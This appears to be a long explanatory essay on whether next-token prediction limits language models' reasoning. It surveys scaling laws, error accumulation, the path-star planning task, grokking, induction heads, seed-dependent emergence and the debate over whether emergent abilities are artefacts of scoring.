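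A network trained on next-token prediction is least likely to learn the abilities it rarely needs. Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones they use most often. An ability that saves 5 bits on one token in ten million would lower the average loss by only 0.0000005 bits per token, so training would push the network towards it very weakly, even if the ability were spotting the decisive step in a proof.

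A model can even beat people at prediction without having their abilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, cite a 2022 study in which language models predicted web text better than humans did. They note that the models may have done so by storing more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning. Gwern's claim that a model with human-level loss must understand what people understand applies only to a model that matches people on every string, because a model could reach the same average loss by predicting names and dates better than people do and reasoning worse.

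The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the optimistic argument into four claims:

- More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss.
- The loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
- A model that got there would have a large share of all human abilities.
- Models become smarter quickly enough along the way to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted everything except the last claim. The abilities people care about might lie in the final sliver of loss just above the entropy of text, where differences are so small that researchers would need much larger test sets to tell them from noise. The scaling law shows how bad this would be. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, reducing the loss above the floor to a hundredth of its present value would take 10^40 times the computing power.

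Small differences in loss can also support the optimists' case. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* notes that a minor improvement could be disproportionately valuable, because the last few tokens a model gets wrong may decide whether it solves a hard problem.

nostalgebraist's main evidence was that BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper once researchers had fine-tuned it. From this nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, though by the time the draft came out its author no longer fully endorsed every claim in it. The prediction looks wrong for the systems of 2026, which have helped to solve open problems in mathematics, though they owe their abilities to reinforcement learning as well as to scale.

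### Whether errors accumulate

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer would be right 13% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time, so longer reasoning would almost always fail.

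The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally risky and every error is independent and fatal. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text went on. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry the 1% risk and the others are safe, the answer is right about 60% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues add that a model's errors tend to differ from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a question 100 times, giving the right answer 40 times and 60 different wrong answers, the most common answer is the right one.

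Models can also correct errors. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly 0.6% of the time without checks. If a proof checker or a software test catches every failed step and the model tries again, it will finish after about 105 attempts at individual steps. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the length of the task.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) restates the pessimistic case for a model that has a limited-precision internal state and adds some uncertainty at every step. Under these idealised assumptions, the model's advantage over guessing decays exponentially over a long unbroken run, but splitting the work into segments with resets stops the uncertainty from building up. Error accumulation is therefore a serious problem mainly where neither the model nor anyone else can reliably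 tell a good step from a bad one.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan consider LeCun's argument incomplete for another reason. The argument concerns a model that has learned a good plan but makes mistakes while carrying it out. They asked whether next-token training teaches the model the plan in the first place, and devised a very simple puzzle for which it didn't.

A path-star graph has a central node with several arms of equal length. In a small example, the centre is 7 and the arms are 7→3→12→5, 7→9→1→8 and 7→4→15→2. The model gets all the links in random order, plus the start (7) and the goal (8), and has to write the path 7, 9, 1, 8. An easy method is to start at the goal and work backwards, since only 1 leads to 8, only 9 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 9.

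During training, however, the model always sees the correct tokens that come before the one it has to predict. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes most of the puzzle trivial:

| Path so far | Next token | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | find out which arm ends at 8 |
| 7, 9 | 1 | look up the link that starts at 9 |
| 7, 9, 1 | 8 | look up the link that starts at 1 |

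The model quickly learns the lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. After that, only the choice of arm can teach the model to work backwards. If the method takes five operations in a row and the network has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five operations right gives no training signal.

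Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. Some were transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and others used an alternative design called Mamba. On new graphs of the same shape, both kinds did no better than picking an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as the lookup explanation predicts.

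When the answer was reversed to 8, 1, 9, 7, even small models trained from scratch learned the task, because each step was now a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct earlier tokens with placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the end of the path first, but on most graphs it couldn't fit even the training data. A later method, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It solves close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape tested.

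Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect harder tasks, but they did not test this. For example, a novelist may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory later resolves, and a model could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan for them.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the wider conclusion. Small changes to the puzzle, such as using arms of different lengths or sometimes placing the goal partway along an arm, made it learnable with ordinary next-token training. The lookup shortcut was still available in these versions. Frydenlund argues that the changes all gave the model easier parts of the same problem to learn from. The results show that next-token training can teach this kind of search, but none of the methods scaled well to larger graphs,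 so it remains open how far such training can go.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node on the correct arm. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it had no shorter versions to learn from. A small transformer learned to search three steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o learned to search five. Training directly on six or more steps failed completely, but models that had learned on shorter arms could sometimes search up to eight steps ahead. Xu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs searched at least 15 steps ahead.

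The mixture of problems in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the shortcut. Natural text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which makes it easier to learn from than the original puzzle. But it may contain few easier versions of a kind of thinking that nobody has written down.

### How much a model can compute per token

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations one after another before it has to answer. If someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, a person can follow along for any number of swaps and then say where each cup ended up. A transformer that has to answer immediately must combine all the swaps within the same layers, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

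William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023 by proving that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using gates that take majority votes. Complexity theorists widely believe that tracking five objects through arbitrarily long shuffles lies outside this class, but they haven't proved it. The result also doesn't show how many swaps it would take for a particular model to fail.

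Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model writes the position of every cup after each swap, it only has to apply one swap to the latest list. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the number of steps it writes can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. Producing output one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent general computation, as long as the model can write enough steps.

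Training may not find a method even if a model can represent it. In the star-graph experiments, Xu and colleagues also taught models to write out the backward search. After only 20 training updates, these models solved graphs that needed 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached only seven steps when it had to answer immediately, even with examples in the prompt. Small transformers have done better when trained on a suitable mixture of problems, so the theoretical bound doesn't explain this result. The result reflects how hard it is to discover a long hidden procedure, or to carry one out, without writing anything down.

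The no-ceiling argument faces a difficulty when applied to pretraining. Yudkowsky observed that people spend hours or days on much of the text that a model has to predict on the spot. When an author publishes a conclusion without the steps that led to it, a base model has to reach it within one pass through its layers, which may be impossible for some conclusions. Reinforcement learning may get around this, because it can reward useful steps that no author published.

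### "Just a next-token predictor"

A simple objective can produce a complicated system, and knowing the objective doesn't reveal how the system works. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses an analogy with evolution to answer the common argument that language models cannot be thinking because they only predict the next token. By the same reasoning, humans would be "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet people also do mathematics.

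Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point about learning within one lifetime. According to influential theories in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child can learn to predict how a teacher will finish "three plus three is" by learning to add, and the child is then adding, even though the skill was learned through prediction.

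The evolution analogy shows that a simple objective *can* lead to cognition, but not that next-token prediction has done so. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the environment of human evolution may have been richer than online text, and they do not argue that language models have cognition. Optimists also cannot infer cognition from a model's success at prediction, because the objective does not determine the mechanism the model learns. The path-star models, for example, fitted their training data perfectly by learning a lookup.

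Hussain and colleagues do not reject two kinds of criticism: evidence of specific failures, and arguments that identify what is missing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offer an argument of the second kind when they distinguish the form of language from its meaning and doubt that a system can learn meaning from form alone. Unlike critics who say only "it's just prediction", they name a missing capacity, so people can debate whether text supplies it.

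### LeCun's case for learning from more than text

LeCun's broader objection is that text is the wrong thing to predict. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a mid-2026 report by the AI news site Transformer, quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His alternative is a world model, a system that learns how the world behaves from video and other observations and uses what it learns to predict the results of its actions.

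LeCun proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model has to assign a probability to every word, and some video models predict every pixel. JEPA instead compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unnecessary detail, and predicts that summary. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs to develop the approach, and the company has raised more than $1 billion.

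The case rests largely on how efficiently people learn. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. Waymo's system isn't a language model, though, so the comparison doesn't reveal a weakness specific to language models. A new driver also brings years of experience of moving around in the world. No one has yet shown that world models would close the gap. They need large amounts of data that are harder to collect than text, and the head of Odyssey, a company that builds them, described current ones as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

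Sutskever has moved some way towards the sceptics. In Patel's second *Ilya Sutskever* interview (2025), Sutskever said that the models generalise inadequately and suggested that this could help explain why they do better on tests than in practical use. Transformer quotes him as saying that the "age of scaling" has given way to another age of research.

JEPA also learns by prediction, so LeCun's objection is to what language models predict and the data they learn from. If he is right, a model trained on text alone should still need far more experience than a person to learn a new physical skill, even as developers scale it up and its loss on text keeps falling.

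## Sudden learning in small models under controlled conditions

Researchers can train a small network hundreds of times, save copies of it throughout training and study its internal workings afterwards. Doing this with a leading laboratory's largest model would be far too expensive. Small models are therefore the best place to look for a sharp break in performance together with a new mechanism, which are two of the signs of a new level of cognition. Several experiments on small models found sharp breaks, but the mechanism had often been forming long before the scores changed.

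### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 ÷ 5 = 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no information about digits or size. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

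The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half barely improved for 100,000 steps, but was nearly perfect after about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

The rise looks so sudden partly because their graph shows steps on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 100,000 to a million is the same as from 100 to 1,000. The rise took many more steps than the wait before it.

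The delay also depends on how the experiment is set up. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, to emphasise how late the improvement could come. When they trained networks on more of a table, scores on seen and unseen examples rose closer together in time. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-style tasks. On some of Power and colleagues' tables, the network only memorised its training examples. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this happened even when the examples made up 95% of the table.

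### Taking a grokked network apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The trained network adds by rotation:

1. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, for several values of k.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
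3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these values over all k, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 100 + 20 is 120, or 7 modulo 113. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer, 15, scores 0.998, so the network could easily give the wrong one. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores 1.4.

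Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while deleting everything except those five slightly improved it. They could then go back through the saved copies and measure how well each one did with only the five frequencies, or without them:

| Passes through the training data | Unseen sums | Inside the network |
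|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | poor | it memorises the training sums and doesn't use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | still poor | the rotation method forms and gradually takes over on the training sums |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | sudden improvement | weight decay removes the memorised answers |

The new mechanism was therefore mostly in place before the test score jumped, and dating it by the score would put it thousands of passes too late. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns more generally that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. If an ability can appear after a little more training, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one.

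Nanda and colleagues could build their measures only because they already had the finished network and knew which frequencies to look for. The measures are specific to this kind of task and don't predict when the jump will come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later offered a theory of how the frequencies arise from random starting weights, but it also covers only small networks trained on addition.

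### Hidden progress on a flat curve

Grokking happens when a network trains on the same examples many times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar delay when the network was given fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to memorise.

Their task uses a secret set of positions in a string of random bits. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. A learner that has two of the positions right but the third wrong still gets only half the answers right, which is no better than guessing. The path-star puzzle has the same difficulty, since a mostly correct method gets no partial credit.

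Many kinds of network learned the task anyway. For most of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that this drop was not a lucky guess at the end of a blind search, although it looks like one. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. How long a run took also depended mainly on its random starting weights, and much less on which examples it received.

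Training changes the weights for the secret positions slightly more than the others, and these small differences build up. The researchers saw this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. They also proved that, for an idealised network, the error stays above 49% for nearly all the time before the network solves the task.

A network may therefore be learning while its curve is flat, but a flat curve doesn't prove that it is, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star models stayed at chance.

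### Induction heads

The clearest sudden change in models trained on ordinary text involves a mechanism called an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

The layers of a transformer contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose that a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model receives as the tokens "the", "D", "urs" and "leys", and that the text has now reached "the D-urs" again. Two heads work together:

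1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries a mark that it came after "urs".
2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after an earlier "urs", and finds "leys".
3. The later head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

The method works for any tokens, including random sequences absent from the training data, so it is a general rule rather than a stored phrase. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also completed more abstract patterns, in which the earlier example was similar but not identical to the current text.

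"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. A model that uses what came earlier should predict the later token better. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. For the large models, this was 1% to 2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

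It also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they now gave a higher probability to another "Dursley".

Two experiments tested whether the heads caused the improvement. Single-layer models never developed induction heads or much in-context learning, as expected if the process needs two layers. When the researchers altered the design so that one head could do both jobs, single-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing induction heads from trained attention-only models also removed almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. It rests mostly on the heads forming and in-context learning improving at the same time, judged from about 15 saved copies. Both changes could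 result from something broader, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

Induction heads are a good candidate for a new level of cognition under three of the criteria, because they involve a sharp break, a known mechanism and a new way of learning. But the break comes early in training, even in models with two layers. GPT-2 and GPT-3 presumably both went through it, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measured it, was also about equally strong in models of very different sizes, whereas GPT-3's gain from worked examples grew with model size. The two measures must therefore reflect partly different abilities.

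*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes experiments in which small transformers predicted sequences generated from tables of probabilities, with between 8 and 1,024 tables in the training data. The networks behaved in one of four ways, depending on the number of tables and the stage of training. Two of these behaviours relied on memorised tables and two generalised to new ones, and they differed in attention patterns as well as predictions. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 recognises tasks or learns them. These small models did both, and the variety of the training data affected which one they did.

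Researchers have made some progress in explaining the timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal task in which just three directions of change in the weights account for the new induction head. In this task, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait.

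### Other transitions during language training

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an abrupt change in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At intervals they collected its output, counted the correct and incorrect words, and measured the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. They also compared the word statistics with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. A variance below the mean indicates a more regular pattern.

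These measures changed together at a distinct point early in training, when real words replaced random fragments. The ordinary loss curves didn't show this change. Grokking looks dramatic partly because it is plotted on a logarithmic axis, but Hong and Hong also found this change on a linear one.

One small model and one collection of plays are not enough to support their conclusion that such transitions are a general feature of language-model training. The measures all come from the same generated words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gradual improvement in spelling can also look abrupt, because a string of letters either is a word or isn't. They did not identify an internal mechanism, and learning to spell is very different from learning to reason.

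*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (November 2026) reports an internal change in a larger model. It examines 19 saved copies of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two measures of the model's internal processing jumped together between training steps 256 and 512. Since the jump falls between two saved copies, it could have taken ten steps or all 256.

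In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense occurs only in an infinitely large system, so no experiment on a finite network can prove that one has occurred. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) acknowledges this about its own experiments on BERT, in which attention heads took on specialised roles. It also found that networks with different random starts varied more near the transition, which is another sign physicists would expect. It suggests using this variation to locate such transitions.

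### The role of chance

A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two models that differ only in their seed usually end up with almost the same loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that one can still have an ability that the other lacks (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025).

In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew fairly steadily. The following invented figures show why this matters, assuming that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores zero:

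| Model size | Models that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A laboratory that trained one model of each size would probably see a jump from 0% to 90%, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. The average rises smoothly, yet no individual model scores near 54%. The jump in each model is real, and the chance of getting it changes gradually with size.

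The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the split isn't just a result of the marking. They also found what looks like a true threshold. Models with one layer never learned the longer sums, however wide they were. With three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most didn't until the models were larger. Someone who does only one run per size could therefore badly overestimate the size an ability requires.

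Models learning grammar split in a similar way. English speakers turn "the bird that can sing does fly" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, which gives "does the bird that can sing fly?" A learner could wrongly conclude from simpler sentences that the first auxiliary moves, which gives "can the bird that sing does fly?" Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models on examples that fitted both rules. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, and some applied the wrong one every time. Nearly all three-layer models scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. An average of 70% could therefore come from a group of similar models or from two groups that each follow a different rule consistently.

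Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, an existing half-billion-parameter model, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further, 80 times, on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. But the split was mainly between models that had relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer and models that hadn't, so it is weak evidence about reasoning. With the 10% mixture, a version three times as large scored around chance or better in every run.

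### Skills learned one at a time

If abilities appear suddenly, it is not obvious why the overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud and colleagues, who proposed that networks learn skills in separate chunks, showed that the two fit together if some skills are much more useful than others. They rank the skills by how often a model needs them and assume that the share of predictions that depend on skill number k is

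p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss above the floor of approximately

L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

This has the same form as a scaling law. For a worked example, let α = 1. The most common skill is then involved in 61% of predictions, the second in 15% and the third in 7%. If every missing skill costs the same amount each time the model needs it, the loss falls like this:

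| Skills learned | Loss above the floor, compared with no skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Learning the 101st skill removes only about 0.006% of the original loss. The model goes from not having the skill to having it completely, but the drop in loss is too small to see on the loss curve.

Real models improve far more slowly. For the Pythia series, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, which would mean that halving the remaining loss takes about 4,000 times as many skills. The theory also suggests a way to forecast when a model will learn a skill. If training time is inversely proportional to how often the model needs the skill, one needed a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn.

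Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 versions of the secret-positions task, some much more common than others. The network learned each version abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single skill. For most tokens, the loss fell over several sizes. That could mean that most tokens depend on many skills, or that learning in language models is gradual. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

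*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that this theory usually underestimates how fast models improve with training time. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which the time needed to reach a skill is proportional to the skill's place in the order of learning.

### Combinations of skills

Abilities can also appear suddenly when a task needs several skills at once, because steady improvement in each skill produces a much steeper rise in success on the whole task. If a problem needs five independent skills and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves 3% of such problems. At 90% each, it solves 59%.

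Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a different result because the errors in their theory aren't independent. They assume that each passage of text draws on a random handful of skills, and that a model's loss above the floor reflects the passages it misunderstands. The model is then not much more likely to misunderstand a passage that needs both irony and arithmetic than one that needs irony alone. They prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

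Under the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the loss above the floor set by the unpredictability of language. The total loss changes little because most of it is that floor, but the model's comprehension errors fall by about half.

The theory is most interesting for its bearing on the claim that a model only repeats what it has read. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 416 trillion combinations of four. If every thousand tokens of training text drew on ten skills, each thousand would contain 210 combinations of four, and even DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would contain at most about 7 trillion. A model that was competent at even 10% of the combinations, or 42 trillion, would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen in training.

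This conclusion depends on the assumption that skills are mixed at random, but in real text some skills often occur together and others rarely do. Arora and Goyal also take the scaling law as given and don't describe what happens inside the network. People often cite their work to explain sudden abilities, but Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually.

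### Percolation

The third theory does produce a sharp threshold. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues compare learning to percolation, in which scattered links join into a connected network.

Suppose a text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking. A learner could infer that a lawyer might be stoic, because "lawyer" is linked to "stoic" through "walking" and "man". "Telephone" has no such link if it appears only with "ringing". When there are few links, each new one joins small groups of words and allows few new inferences. Near a critical number of links, the groups are large enough that a few more links connect most of them, and many inferences become possible almost at once.

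With E things and K properties, and links placed at random, the critical fraction of possible pairs is roughly

p = 1/√(E × K)

Lubana and colleagues invented a language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Each class has 90 things and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible pairs. The formula puts the threshold at 0.25% of them, or about 400 pairs. With four times as many properties, the threshold would be about 800 pairs.

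The researchers trained a small transformer on sentences from this language. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to pair things with descriptions it had never seen applied to them. Its accuracy on these descriptions eventually reached 30% to 35%, whereas memorising pairs alone would have given at most 20%. This last change took more training steps when the language had more descriptive properties, as the percolation theory predicts.

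Lubana and colleagues count a sudden improvement as emergence only if several tasks improve together and the model has learned some structure that explains why. This is a better test for a new level of cognition than a jump alone, because in Michaud and colleagues' theory a jump may only mean that the model has learned one rare skill. Grammar and induction heads, by contrast, help with many tasks at once.

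### From small models to general reasoning

The researchers chose the rules for all the artificial tasks, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a similar list of the parts of general reasoning. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit in a one-layer network, and they expected larger models to use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks.

If reasoning in a leading model consists of thousands of separate skills, the model may acquire each one abruptly while its loss and average test scores improve smoothly. It would then not begin to reason at any single moment. If reasoning instead depends on a few structures that many tasks share, many abilities could improve together. The experiments on small models show that both patterns can occur, but they don't show which one describes reasoning in a large model.

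The loss curve is unlikely to distinguish between them. Induction heads made a visible bump because text is full of repeated words and names, but a structure that mattered only in difficult proofs would not make one. On the other hand, a sudden improvement in one leading model could be partly luck, and its developers can't afford to train it another 80 times to check.

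## Ability measured against model size: real jumps and artefacts of scoring

Most evidence about abilities that appear suddenly in large models comes from graphs of test scores against model size, with a single model at each point. From 2022 to 2024, researchers debated whether the jumps in these graphs were real. The models they studied are now obsolete, and current models score well on most of the tests. But researchers learned from the debate how much such graphs can establish, and it led to better methods of predicting a model's scores before training it.

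### The 2022 survey

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a graph, scores stay close to chance up to some model size and then climb well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the climb.

They gathered results from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They measured scale mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. These are some of their examples:

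| Test | Family | Training compute at which scores rose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
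| Word in Context, telling apart senses of a word | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Results on Word in Context show the risk of inferring a permanent limit from one model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the architecture or next-token prediction itself. PaLM had the same basic design and training objective, and its 62-billion-parameter version also scored near chance. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about ten times the compute, scored clearly above chance.

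Some techniques also worked only in models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) improved LaMDA's results on mathematics problems only in versions trained with at least about 10²³ FLOPs. Fine-tuning on instructions worsened performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

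Wei and colleagues therefore warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Better data or training can lower it. LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. In a passage that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, Wei and colleagues also wrote that many abilities improve smoothly with scale, some get worse, and others never rise above chance.

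Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, which was that many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers and so could make steady progress look sudden. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct.

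### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the average score is p¹⁰.

| p | Share of answers entirely right, p¹⁰ | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

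When p improves from 0.50 to 0.80, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by only 11 points. When p improves from 0.90 to 0.99, it makes about one fewer mistake and its score rises by 55 points. On a test of 200 questions, the model with p = 0.50 would probably get none right, so it would seem unable to do the task at all.

This is the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used it to argue that researchers had created many of the reported jumps by their choice of metric. Having too few questions in a test, or too few large models in a model family, would exaggerate the jumps further.

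Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved gradually with size. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got answers entirely right more often than chance.

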